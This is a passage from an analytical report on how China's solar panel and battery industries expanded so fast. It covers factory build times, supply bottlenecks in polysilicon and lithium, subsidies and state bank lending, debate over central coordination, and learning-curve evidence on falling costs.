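Tesla broke ground in Shanghai in early 2019 and finished the factory about a year later. Denain and Rivière count eight months from its groundbreaking to trial production. They estimate that a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and 6 to 9 at best, while one in most Western countries takes at least two years. Converting an existing plant can be faster in the West. Ford switched a large factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

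The times in the table don't all start at the same point. The three to four months for Chinese cell and module plants run from the final decision to invest, but Tesla's eight months run from groundbreaking and leave out earlier planning. Permits can take longer than construction. The Cortez pipeline in the United States, which carries carbon dioxide over 800 km, took eight years to complete, including two years of construction. Once production starts, a new plant typically takes another one to two years to approach its full rate, and many battery plants take longer.

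#### Why long build times need not limit growth

An industry that needs 40 GWh of new capacity can start ten 4 GWh plants on the same day. If each takes a year to build, all ten open a year later. A hundred plants would take no longer, provided there were enough builders and machines. A longer build time means firms must start earlier, but it doesn't limit how many plants they can build at once.

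Long build times do slow growth if firms match their investment to the industry's present size. The next table extends the invented example, in which 5% of capacity closes each year. The middle column assumes that firms always start new plants equal to 40% of current capacity. The last column shows how much capacity they would have to start building to keep growing at 35%.

| Extra delay before plants open | Doubling time if firms start 40% a year | Starts needed for 35% growth |
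|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years | 40% of current capacity a year |
| 1 year | 2.9 years | 54% |
| 3 years | 4.0 years | 98% |

With a three-year delay, 35% growth is still possible, but each year firms must start almost as much capacity as the whole industry already has. They must pay for those plants long before the plants earn anything, and bet on demand three years ahead. A Chinese module maker that can open a plant within four months takes a much smaller risk because it can wait until orders arrive.

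A sudden jump in demand is different, because nobody has started the extra plants in advance. Output can rise only as far as existing factories allow until the first new ones open. Denain and Rivière treat build times as a delay of this kind at the start of a rapid expansion. After that, more plants can open every month if firms kept starting them while the first were being built.

### Machines, copied designs and suppliers

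Building many plants at once takes many sets of machines, which China makes. The world's top ten suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment are all there, according to the IEA. A new cell maker can buy a complete production line instead of developing its own process. The supplier has already matched the line's furnaces, coating machines and printers to one another, and the cell maker can install several identical lines side by side.

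Equipment makers face larger swings in demand than the factories they supply. China's solar module capacity grew by 28% a year between 2015 and 2020 and by 56% a year between 2020 and 2023. If 5% of capacity closed each year, yearly orders for new lines rose from 33% of existing capacity to 61%. Equipment makers therefore had to nearly double their output to support the faster growth, and raise it further because the industry itself was larger. If capacity stopped growing, orders would fall to the 5% needed to replace closed lines, plus any refits of old ones.

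Copying a plant design saves time as well as engineering work. In nuclear power, for example, the IEA reports that builders of China's first AP1000 reactors, an American design, took an average of 42 months from the start of work to the installation of the pressure vessel. They took 21 months for the next series. Copying saves less time on a solar module plant, which takes only a few months to build, but it also removes the risk that an untested layout will not work.

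Suppliers close to the factory speed up construction and repairs. The IEA attributes China's low factory costs partly to industrial clusters that contain the whole supply chain, along with larger factories and experience from building earlier ones. Solar factories in China are on average six times as large as those in advanced economies. With larger factories, an expansion requires fewer separate projects. Seven factories of the size JinkoSolar announced would have covered all the module capacity the world added in 2023.

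A new plant needs people who know how to run its machines. Large battery firms in Asia often move experienced workers to new plants to train recruits, and these workers can make up as much as 30% of a new plant's staff. In the hypothetical industry, where new plants equal 40% of existing capacity each year, this would take up to 12% of the old plants' workers every year, and the old plants could probably replace them. If the industry were doubling every year, the old plants would lose over 30%, and the shortage of experienced staff might become a serious constraint.

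Expanding this fast also takes many new workers. The IEA estimated in 2022 that each gigawatt of solar capacity creates about 1,300 manufacturing jobs. At that ratio, the 2023 expansion would have required about 500,000 new workers, roughly as many as the whole industry employed when the IEA made its estimate. The actual number was probably lower, because newer plants are more automated and many ran well below capacity.

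Firms outside China can buy the same machines, but their plants have not matched Chinese ones. The IEA attributes over 40% of the difference in battery production costs between China and Europe to China's higher manufacturing efficiency, which includes less scrap and less downtime. Access to the machines is also uncertain. In October 2025 China announced export controls on several kinds of battery manufacturing equipment, then suspended them for a year after negotiations with the United States. A country copying China's expansion may have to develop its own equipment makers first, and the build times above do not include that step.

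### The polysilicon shortage of 2021–22

Fast factory growth is less useful if suppliers grow more slowly. At the end of 2021, the world's wafer, cell and module factories could make at least twice as much as buyers wanted, but polysilicon was scarce. The price of polysilicon quadrupled within a year, the IEA reported in July 2022, and panel prices rose by about 20%.

Much of the mismatch between module and polysilicon capacity comes from the difference in build times. When demand for panels rises, a firm can open a module plant within months, but a polysilicon plant may take three years to build and longer to reach full output. To be ready for the boom of 2021, polysilicon makers would have had to start building in about 2018 or 2019, when they had little reason to expect it.

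Firms kept building module factories during the polysilicon shortage. World module capacity more than doubled between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, although many of those factories could not have obtained enough polysilicon to run at full rate.

The bottleneck lasted about two years and eased as new polysilicon plants opened. In mid-2022 the consultancy Clean Energy Associates forecast that polysilicon capacity would reach 536 GW by the end of 2023, according to PV Tech's *Global polysilicon capacities to reach 536GW by year-end 2023*. That was more than twice the level two years earlier, but still far too low. By then, China alone had enough capacity for about 920 GW, even at 2.5 grams of polysilicon per watt.

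By the end of 2024, the world's polysilicon plants could supply three times the roughly 540 GW of solar panels installed that year. Long build times probably contributed to both this excess and the earlier shortage. High prices in 2021 and 2022 gave many firms the same reason to build, and much of the capacity they started building opened after the shortage ended.

### The lithium price spike of 2022

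According to the IEA, lithium prices fell by 75% between early 2018 and late 2020, then rose tenfold during 2021 and 2022. They crashed in 2023, ending the year at about half their early 2018 level. In early 2025 they were 35% lower than a year before and roughly back to their level at the end of 2015, although demand had grown sixfold since then.

The supply of lithium must have caught up with demand for prices to stay low for two years. Battery production rose by 45% in 2023, the year lithium prices crashed, and demand for batteries kept growing afterwards, so weak demand cannot explain such a long fall. Buyers may have used up their stocks instead of buying more lithium, but only for a while.

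The extra lithium must have come mostly from existing mines that raised their output and from projects already well advanced when prices began to rise. Deposits discovered in response to the high prices couldn't have supplied it, because mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production, according to the IEA. Exploration and feasibility studies often took 12 of those years, and construction took four to five. The low prices of 2020 had probably delayed some of the advanced projects, which would have made the shortage worse.

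Battery makers kept expanding through the spike in lithium prices, even though lithium is by far the largest material cost in a battery. The high price raised costs for about two years, but they still added about 620 GWh of capacity in 2022 and almost 780 GWh in 2023.

The shortage could have lasted longer if fewer lithium projects had been ready. Demand that doubles every two years grows four- to sixfold in the time it takes to build a mine, and more than 250-fold in the 16 years from discovery to production. Factories can expand at that pace only as long as mining companies still have explored deposits left to develop, or manufacturers can find ways to use less of the material.

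## Who paid for the expansion, and was it coordinated?

European subsidies for solar power paid for much of the early growth of China's solar factories. Chinese electricity customers and taxpayers took over after about 2012. Chinese cities, provinces and state-owned banks helped firms finance the factories. The central government backed the industry but had little control over how much capacity firms built. It had more control over the battery industry, because it subsidised electric cars and for several years decided which battery makers could benefit from the subsidies.

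### Who bought the panels?

Solar power cost far more than power from coal or gas in the 2000s, so few people would have bought panels without support. Germany, Spain and other countries offered feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owner of a solar installation a fixed, above-market price for its electricity. *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?* (Nahm 2023) shows that two large Chinese manufacturers, Trina and Yingli, relied heavily on buyers in these countries.

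| Share of revenue (%) | Trina 2007 | Trina 2010 | Trina 2013 | Yingli 2007 | Yingli 2010 | Yingli 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 31 | 24 | 10 | 22 | 57 | 18 |
| Spain | 50 | 22 | 2 | 64 | 6 | 1 |
| United States | – | 14 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| China | 2 | 4 | 33 | 2 | 5 | 34 |

Chinese firms made 1.34 GW of solar modules in 2007, but developers installed only 0.02 GW in China. When Spain cut its support after the 2008 financial crisis, Spain's share of Yingli's revenue fell from 64% to 6% in two years, while Germany's share rose from 22% to 63%.

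Feed-in tariffs explain why there were buyers, but not why the buyers chose Chinese panels, since German and Japanese manufacturers could sell into the same markets. The OECD's *Government support in the solar and wind value chains* (2024) suggests that lower costs and production subsidies also helped Chinese firms. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly rich countries.)

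China's central government began supporting solar installations nationally in 2009 by paying up to half the cost of grid-connected projects, and it added a national feed-in tariff in 2011. Installations in China were equal to 4% of the country's panel output in 2010 and 15% in 2012, and by 2013 they may have been over 40%. In 2013 the government raised its target for total installations by 2015 from 21 GW to 35 GW, and developers reached 43 GW by that date. When the government weakened its support in 2018 by cutting the tariff and introducing auctions, installations fell 17% below the previous year's level.

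A surcharge on electricity bills was supposed to fund the tariff, but it never raised enough. Nahm reports that in 2022 the finance ministry had to provide $63 billion for overdue payments to solar and wind operators. That is more than China invested in solar factories between 2011 and mid-2022. The comparison is loose because the payments included wind, but it suggests China spent more public money on creating demand than on building factories.

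Electric-car subsidies did a similar job for batteries. In 2010 the government began a trial in five cities that paid private buyers 3,000 yuan per kilowatt-hour of battery, up to 60,000 yuan for a fully electric car. It later extended purchase subsidies to the whole country and ended them after 2022. From 2015 to 2019 the industry ministry also published a list of approved battery makers, and in practice a car needed a listed battery to qualify for subsidies. The list left out LG Chem and Samsung SDI, Korean firms with battery plants in China. This reserved most of the subsidised market for Chinese firms such as CATL and BYD.

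These policies probably explain more of the growth in batteries before 2020 than after. The approved list was gone by then, and the national purchase subsidy ended a few years later, although buyers still received tax relief.

### Who financed the factories?

City governments were often early investors. In 2001 the city of Wuxi put $6 million into Suntech, later one of the industry's largest firms, in return for 75% of its shares. Cities also offered cheap land and lower taxes, partly because local growth and employment counted towards their officials' promotion. Private investors came in a few years later, when Suntech, Trina and Yingli sold shares in New York between 2005 and 2007.

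State banks offered much larger sums. Media estimates cited by Nahm put the banks' credit lines to Chinese wind and solar firms at $47 billion between 2010 and 2012, although the firms had drawn only a fraction of this by the end of 2011. Another estimate puts loans for factory expansion, backed by cities and provinces, at $18 billion up to 2012.

The banks were also lenient. In 2009 a group of Chinese banks gave Trina a five-year credit line of $303 million, including $269 million for new capacity. Trina broke the loan's conditions on profit in 2011, and the lead bank waived them. That same year, the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to lend it another $180 million. Trina broke other conditions in 2012 and got another waiver. Its module capacity grew from 600 MW in 2009 to 2,400 MW in 2012, doubling every 18 months. Utilisation across China's solar industry fell from just over 60%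 in 2009 to just under 50% in 2011, so lenders who worried more about repayment would probably have stopped some of this construction.

Nahm found little public evidence of interest rates far below the market, with rates ranging from 2.5% to 8.5%. But the OECD counts cheap borrowing among the main subsidies to solar firms. The difference may be partly because an ordinary interest rate is still cheap for a firm that is breaking its loan conditions. The OECD also counts bank acceptances, notes in which a bank promises to pay a firm's supplier later. These notes made up 38% of the debt of the Chinese solar firms that used them in 2023, and they typically cost only 0.05% of their face value.

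Solar panels were the most subsidised industrial product between 2005 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026). Grants, income-tax relief and cheap borrowing together averaged nearly 3.2% of firms' revenue, compared with 0.9% across all 15 sectors in the OECD's database. Chinese firms received the most. Local authorities in China can, for example, grant a firm high-technology status, which cuts its income-tax rate from 25% to 15%.

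Subsidies of 3.2% of revenue were far too small to pay for the factories directly. At 2023 prices and 60% utilisation, a gigawatt of module capacity earned about $150 million a year, so the subsidies came to about $4.8 million. World capacity grew by 54% that year, which would cost about $100 million per existing gigawatt even at Chinese building costs. The subsidies would therefore have covered about 5% of the expansion. The true share was probably higher in China, and the OECD's measure leaves out some support, such as cheap materials from other subsidised industries. The measure also counts only the discount on a loan, although the whole loan helps pay for a factory. State support probably mattered most by giving firms access to credit they could not otherwise have obtained.

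Retained profits covered at most about half of the expansion in 2023. Some of the rest came from outside the industry. JA Solar, another large manufacturer, told its shareholders that leading companies from other industries had entered the business as the market grew after 2021.

### Did city subsidies cause the growth?

In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese cities that subsidised the solar industry with cities that did not, to test whether the subsidised firms would have grown anyway. They read about 2,000 policy documents and found 78 city-level subsidies, the earliest from 2007. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 city regions had adopted at least one.

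- Demand subsidies pay for installing panels. Beijing offered 1 yuan per watt in 2010. Thirty cities had them.
- Production subsidies pay for making panels. Hefei offered 12% of the cost of a new production line in 2018. Nineteen cities had them.
- Innovation subsidies pay for research. Guilin offered 10,000 yuan to firms whose research centres gained provincial certification. Ten cities had them, all alongside production subsidies.

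The researchers then matched these policies to records of 1,718 panel makers from 2004 to 2020. Using synthetic difference-in-differences, they compared each group of cities that adopted a subsidy in the same year with cities that never adopted one. They weighted the comparison cities so that the two groups had followed parallel paths before the subsidy began. The estimated effect is the change in the gap between the groups afterwards.

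The table gives the estimates on a roughly logarithmic scale, so an effect of *x* multiplies the outcome by about e^*x*. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Any subsidy | Demand | Production | Production and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.50* | 0.24 | 0.87* | 1.06* |
| Number of firms | 0.21* | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.41* |
| Revenue | 0.99* | 0.06 | 1.77* | 2.50* |
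| Module capacity (to 2013) | 2.10* | 0.59 | 2.50* | 2.93* |
| Exports (to 2016) | 3.19* | 1.15 | 4.30* | 6.09* |

An effect of 0.50 on patents means an increase of about 64%, or 8.4 extra patents a year in an average city. The effects lasted at least 13 years after a subsidy began. They were about as large when patents cited by later inventors counted for more, so firms were not simply filing worthless patents to please officials.

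The larger estimates are much less precise. Production subsidies multiplied solar revenue by about six, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 20. Many cities also had almost no solar industry at the start, so a single new factory could produce a very high growth rate.

Demand may still have mattered despite the weak results for demand subsidies. A developer who receives a subsidy in Beijing can buy panels from a factory in Jiangsu, so the benefit goes elsewhere. European and national feed-in tariffs raised demand for factories in every Chinese city at once, so comparing cities is a poor way to measure their effect.

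#### From cities to the whole country

When presenting the study in July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues reported that a subsidy in one city also raised patents, revenue and exports in adjacent cities. Its effects on those cities' capacity and number of firms were unclear. This is evidence that subsidised cities did not grow by taking business from their neighbours. They could still have taken it from more distant cities, in which case the country would have gained little.

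To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model of solar firms trading across all 358 cities and abroad. They set subsidies at 16% of production costs, 8% of the cost of solar power to buyers and 12% of the cost of innovating, because these rates roughly reproduced the measured effects on revenue and patents. Then they ran the model again without subsidies.

| Change from 2006 to 2020 in the model | With city subsidies | Without |
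|---|---|---|
| Firms filing patents | 6.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Revenue | 6.0-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Price | down 50% | down 25% |

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that city subsidies explain 40–50% of the changes in innovation, revenue and prices in their model. The modeled changes are smaller than the real ones. Real panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019.

The model's results still give a rough idea of how much the subsidies shortened doubling times. Quantity, measured as revenue divided by price, rose about 12-fold with the subsidies and 4.9-fold without them, so the subsidies account for about 36% of the doublings. China's actual module output doubled every 2.0 years between 2007 and 2020. If city subsidies contributed the same share of those doublings, output without them would have doubled about every 3.1 years. This crude extrapolation suggests that the subsidies made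 a fast-growing industry grow considerably faster.

The researchers also estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 including avoided climate damage. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers count the industry's extra revenue as a benefit. Much of that revenue paid for workers and materials that other industries could have used.

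In the model, shifting the same budget towards innovation would have raised the return to $5.24 per dollar before climate benefits. Direct evidence for this is limited because no city subsidised innovation alone, and the confidence intervals for production subsidies with and without innovation support overlap widely. The result also depends heavily on how much firms learn from one another's research. Halving that effect in the model cuts the innovation-heavy policy's gain to electricity consumers from 52% to 27%.

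The study also omits support that wasn't listed in a policy document with a stated amount. Wuxi's investment in Suntech, for example, came six years before the first subsidy in the data. If subsidising cities also gave firms cheap land or loans informally, the estimated effect of the recorded subsidies includes the effect of that help. If the comparison cities gave such help, the estimates are too low. The data end in 2020, at the start of the 2020–2023 boom.

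### Did anyone coordinate it?

Some of the evidence for national planning comes from China's five-year plans. The 2001–2005 plan named solar as a target industry, and in 2010 the central government put it on a list of seven "strategic emerging industries", which encouraged state banks to lend to solar firms. Solar factories had long relied on European and American machines, but the 2011–2015 solar plan called for Chinese firms to make 80% of the industry's production equipment by 2015. Chinese suppliers now dominate that market.

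The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes much of the later excess capacity to China's 2020 pledge to reach carbon neutrality by 2060. Local governments responded to the pledge by providing solar firms with land, tax breaks and finance, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*.

Nahm argues that the central government mostly reacted to what local governments had already done. The timing supports this for the early years. China's solar manufacturing capacity more than doubled each year between 2006 and 2010, but the first national subsidy for installations came only in 2009, when exports were collapsing. After European subsidy cuts and American tariffs put hundreds of solar firms out of business in 2012 and 2013, the government raised its installation targets to help the surviving firms, whose factories it had not planned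 for.

China's central government also tried to slow the industry down, with little success. In 2009 it warned against "blind expansion" in polysilicon and told officials to restrain new projects. Over the next six years, China's polysilicon capacity grew twice as fast as the rest of the world's, the OECD reports. The provincial governments of Jiangsu and Hebei had their own priorities, planning large increases in panel production during 2011–2015 but only modest growth in local use of renewable power.

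The polysilicon shortage of 2021–22 is further evidence against tight coordination. A planner coordinating the four stages of production would have started polysilicon plants earlier or held back module factories.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. National policy told banks and local officials which industries to favour, and those officials competed to attract factories, but no one made sure that their separate decisions added up to a sensible total. Nahm's account probably understates the importance of the banks, because local governments could not have arranged so much credit without lenders that the central government controlled. Still, the expansion was not coordinated, because the industry repeatedly built far more than the central government wanted.

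Central coordination describes the battery expansion better than the solar one. According to Nahm, the central government set clear technical standards for batteries and wind power and targeted its support more closely than it did for solar. The approved-battery list is one example. Battery makers still ended up with far more capacity than buyers used, so stronger central direction did not prevent overbuilding there either.

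### What would a country have to copy?

If national planning produced the growth, another country could try to copy it with targets, guaranteed demand and subsidies for manufacturers. Growth driven by rivalry between local governments would be harder to copy, because the country would need many local governments with money and land to offer, officials whose careers depend on growth, and banks that keep lending to firms in trouble. It would also have to accept a lot of waste. Nahm doubts that China's experience is a useful lesson for others, partly because much of the capacity sat idle or made outdated products.

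Local variation may not be essential, however. In Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' model, giving every city the same subsidies at the same total cost benefits consumers about as much as the actual subsidies, which varied by city. But the model treats each year separately and has no idle factories, so it cannot show whether a national scheme would have avoided overbuilding.

In 2021, India's government launched a scheme that pays solar manufacturers according to their output. The government also requires the solar projects it supports to buy panels from an approved list of domestic manufacturers. Annual investment in Indian solar factories rose from $84 million in 2018 to $10 billion in 2025, according to *Solar Manufacturing in Asia at a Crossroads* (Pitt, Movalia and Jain, 2026). That is about one doubling a year, though from a tiny base, and Indian firms supplied more than 95% of the money.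 Even with a national scheme, India overbuilt, and it now has enough module capacity to make three times as many panels as it installed in 2025.

The United States also expanded quickly with federal tax credits. Its module capacity grew from 14.5 GW in 2023 to more than 50 GW in early 2025, according to CSIS. India and the United States have both grown fastest in module assembly, where plants are quick to build and parts are available from China. Modules make up about 80% of India's operating solar manufacturing capacity, and American factories still import most of their wafers and cells. Neither country has yet shown that national subsidies can expand the whole supply chain as quickly as China did. CSIS advises the United States to offer stable support and work with leading foreign firms instead of trying to make everything itself.

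## How far did falling costs drive the growth?

Falling costs amplified the growth of solar panels and batteries, but they probably could not have sustained it alone. Subsidies and other outside demand raised sales, higher sales helped lower costs, and lower costs brought in more buyers. The most direct evidence comes from an economic model of electric cars between 2013 and 2020, in which subsidies and battery makers' growing experience together roughly tripled sales. But growth caused only part of the fall in costs, and solar prices fell recently in part because manufacturers were selling at a loss.

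### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Many other products follow roughly the same pattern, now called Wright's law:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and a larger *b* means cost falls faster. Doubling cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). The 20% learning rate for solar panels corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. Ten doublings at that rate reduce cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level.

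Ten doublings also multiply cumulative output about a thousandfold. If it doubles every two and a half years, this takes 25 years, and costs fall by about 8.5% a year.

### The loop between cost and demand

Wright's law can help explain growth only if lower costs lead to more sales. As output rises and costs fall, competition pushes prices down, which opens new markets. Lithium-ion cells, for example, spread from portable electronics to power tools, cars and electricity grids. Battery demand from electric trucks, a more recent market, more than doubled in 2025, according to the IEA. Sales in new markets give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and output rises again.

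The strength of this loop depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which unit sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, a price cut raises the industry's total revenue. Below 1, a price cut reduces revenue, which makes new factories harder to pay for.

For the loop to sustain steady growth by itself, elasticity must reach 1/*b*, not just exceed 1. That threshold is 3.1 at a 20% learning rate and 6.6 at a 10% rate. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies yearly sales by 2^(*b* × elasticity). If yearly sales less than double, the next doubling of cumulative output will take longer than the last.

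Demand for solar panels is probably less sensitive to price than that. In Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' model of Chinese solar firms, city subsidies made the 2020 price a third lower and the quantity sold about 2.4 times as large. If the lower price explained all the extra sales, the elasticity would be about 2.2. The true figure is probably lower, because some subsidies went directly to buyers and Chinese firms may have taken sales from foreign ones.

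In many rich countries, panels also typically make up only 10–15% of the cost of a home rooftop installation, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives*. Making panels 20% cheaper reduces the cost of the installation by only 2–3%. For panel demand to have an elasticity of 3.1 in this market, demand for whole installations would need an elasticity of more than 20. Panels make up a larger share of the cost of big solar farms, so their price matters more there.

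Elasticity can also change as prices fall. A small price cut may raise demand only slightly while solar power costs much more than coal power, but raise it a lot once the two cost about the same.

Even a loop that can't sustain growth alone can speed it up. Suppose that outside forces, such as subsidies and rising incomes, would double sales every *T* years if prices stayed the same. If prices follow costs, the loop shortens this to

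doubling time = *T* × (1 − *b* × elasticity)

The table shows the resulting doubling times when *T* is seven years.

| Elasticity | 10% learning rate | 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 1 | 5.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 4.9 years | 2.5 years |

With a demand elasticity of 2 and a 20% learning rate, the feedback between falling costs and rising sales speeds up slow growth from outside forces enough to match the benchmark's doubling time. With a 10% learning rate, doubling takes about twice as long. The learning rate here should include only cost reductions that extra output causes. Reductions that would have happened anyway also raise sales, but they count as outside forces.

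### Does more output cause lower costs?

A learning curve can't show how far falling costs drove the growth. Suppose university research cuts the cost of panels by 8.5% a year, however many panels factories make, while subsidies raise output by 32% a year. A graph of cost against cumulative output would fit a 20% learning rate almost perfectly, even though making panels had no effect on their cost. A steady fall in the price of silicon or lithium could also make it look as if production were lowering costs.

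*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) includes an extreme example, milk, whose cost fell by about 2% a year over 78 years while cumulative output grew by only 0.7% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives a learning rate of 83%. Dairy farmers' accumulated experience is unlikely to have had such a large effect, so most of the fall probably had other causes. Across the technologies in the paper, forecasts based on cumulative output had errors very similar to those of forecasts based on time alone. The success of past forecasts therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

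Lower costs can also raise output, but standard estimates of learning rates assume that cost has no effect on demand. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks et al., 2015) lists this among the most problematic assumptions behind those estimates. If cheaper panels attract many more buyers, a simple learning curve will probably exaggerate how much production lowers cost.

Steady growth makes it hard to separate the effects of experience and time statistically. When output grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in almost a straight line over time, so the data contain little information about which of the two matters.

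*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War. Military needs largely determined output, so lower costs were not the main reason for making more. Output also rose and fell during the war instead of growing steadily. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

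The researchers used data that included costs for more than 500 products, and attributed about half of the average fall in cost to experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reached a similar conclusion. If the same split applied to solar panels, *b* would fall from 0.32 to 0.16, and the learning rate due to production would be about 11%.

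The wartime data are only a rough guide to solar, because the effect of experience varied greatly between products. Gains from extra equipment can also be mistaken for gains from experience. Lafond and colleagues cite research on Liberty ships, a wartime class of cargo ship, which found that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from additional capital. The wartime data do at least show that some of the link between output and cost is causal.

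### What made panels and cells cheaper?

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) used engineering data to find out why solar panels became cheaper. They wrote an equation for a panel's cost per watt, with variables including the panel's efficiency, the amount and price of silicon, the cost of other materials, and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall in cost from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

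Efficiency affects every part of the cost, because a more efficient panel produces more watts from the same materials and labour. Its contribution is

average cost × ln(new efficiency / old efficiency)

The average is logarithmic, so the contributions of all the variables add up to the total. Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and this average was about $12.30 a watt. Efficiency therefore accounts for about $6 of the $25 fall, or 24%. The next table shows each variable's share of the fall in cost.

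| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Less faulty output | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

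About 90% of the fall in cost, measured in dollars, came before 2001, so the last column mostly reflects a period when factories were tiny. The middle column is more relevant to the benchmark. A typical plant could make 13 MW of panels a year in 2001 and 1,000 MW in 2012. In the study's equation, doubling a factory's size cuts its labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment costs per panel by about 17%.

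*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applies the same method to small cylindrical cells. Their cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. Fitting more charge into a cell of the same size contributed 38% of the fall, because it spread the cost of making each cell over more stored energy. The capacity of a standard cell rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours. Cheaper materials contributed 39%, including 18% from cathode (positive electrode) materials. Larger plants and other changes in non-material costs contributed 14%, although this could be from 1% to 26%.

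Both studies also grouped these changes by cause. Research and development covers work that needs a laboratory or an experimental production line. Economies of scale come from larger plants and bulk buying. Learning by doing covers only small improvements made during routine production. The panel figures for 2001–2012 apply Kavlak and colleagues' grouping to their results for that period.

| Cause | Panels, 1980–2012 | Panels, 2001–2012 | Lithium-ion cells |
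|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 43% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 46% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 4% | 14% |

The grouping involves some guesswork. Kavlak and colleagues, for example, credit half of the savings on materials other than silicon to research and half to scale. In the battery study, research remained the largest cause under nearly all the alternative groupings Ziegler and colleagues tried. More seriously, both studies end near the start of the benchmark period. The battery study also leaves out lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, a cheaper type that made up over 55% of the electric-vehicle batteries deployed in 2025.

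Market growth can matter even when research accounts for a large share of the fall in costs, since firms do more research when they expect to sell more. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market caused about 60% of the fall in panel costs if private firms produced half of the gains from research, and about a third if private research contributed nothing, which they consider unlikely. Applying these shares to the 20% learning rate gives a causal rate of roughly 7–13%. The method is crude, but the range includes the 11% suggested by the wartime evidence.

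### Learning and subsidies in car batteries

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, tried to measure how much cheaper batteries increased electric-car sales and how much making more batteries lowered their cost. Their data cover car sales, prices, subsidies and battery suppliers from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries that accounted for about 95% of the world's electric-car sales.

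Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers inferred them from car prices. They first estimated how buyers respond to prices, which indicates how much profit a carmaker can add to its costs. They then used a model of bargaining between carmakers and battery makers to estimate the battery makers' profit. They subtracted both profits and the estimated cost of the rest of the car from the car's price to get the cost of the battery.

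They then compared each supplier's battery costs with its experience, measured by cumulative output. An efficient supplier might sell more batteries because its costs are low, which would make experience seem to reduce costs more than it does. To avoid this, the researchers used differences in experience that came from government policy. A supplier gained experience faster if its customers' cars happened to qualify for generous subsidies, or if it was on China's list of approved battery makers.

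In the January 2025 version of the study, the learning rate was 13% with few controls. It fell to about 9% after the researchers controlled for steady industry-wide progress, and to 7.5% after they also controlled for factory size and carmakers' own experience. Barwick and colleagues' current abstract gives a revised final figure of 9.2%. Industry studies that use aggregate data report 20–28%, so much of the usual learning curve for batteries may reflect causes other than learning.

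Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the revised study, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs to learning and 34% to industry-wide technological progress. The January version attributed 36% to learning and 40% to technology, so it is uncertain which contributed more. The learning estimate could also be too high if approved Chinese suppliers received other help that lowered their costs, such as cheap land or loans.

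Learning has a much larger share here than the 2% in Ziegler and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies define it differently. Ziegler and colleagues counted only improvements from routine production, while Barwick and colleagues counted any fall in a supplier's costs that accompanied its experience, after allowing for the other causes in their model. This could include savings from research that the supplier did because it was growing.

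The researchers also used their model to estimate electric-car sales without subsidies, without learning, and without either. The totals below are calculated from the increases that Stanford SCCEI reports.

| Scenario, 2013–2020 | Electric cars sold (millions) |
|---|---|
| Neither subsidies nor learning | 3.0 |
| Subsidies only | 3.8 |
| Learning only | 5.8 |
| Both | 9.0 |

Subsidies add about four times as many sales with learning (3.2 million) as without it (0.8 million), because each subsidised car also makes later batteries cheaper. This is strong evidence that the loop amplifies growth, though it depends on the model's estimate of how buyers respond to prices. On average, a 1% price cut raised sales of an individual car model by 3.5%. The elasticity of the whole market was lower, since many of those buyers would otherwise have chosen another electric car. The battery is only about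 a third of the cost of making the car, so demand for batteries responds even less to battery prices.

China's approved list provides some evidence that lower costs opened new markets. The list applied only to cars sold in China, but Chinese suppliers' share of the electric models sold elsewhere also grew, from almost none in 2016 to 11% in 2020. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the policy would have harmed China overall if the government had introduced it five years later, when battery makers had less left to learn.

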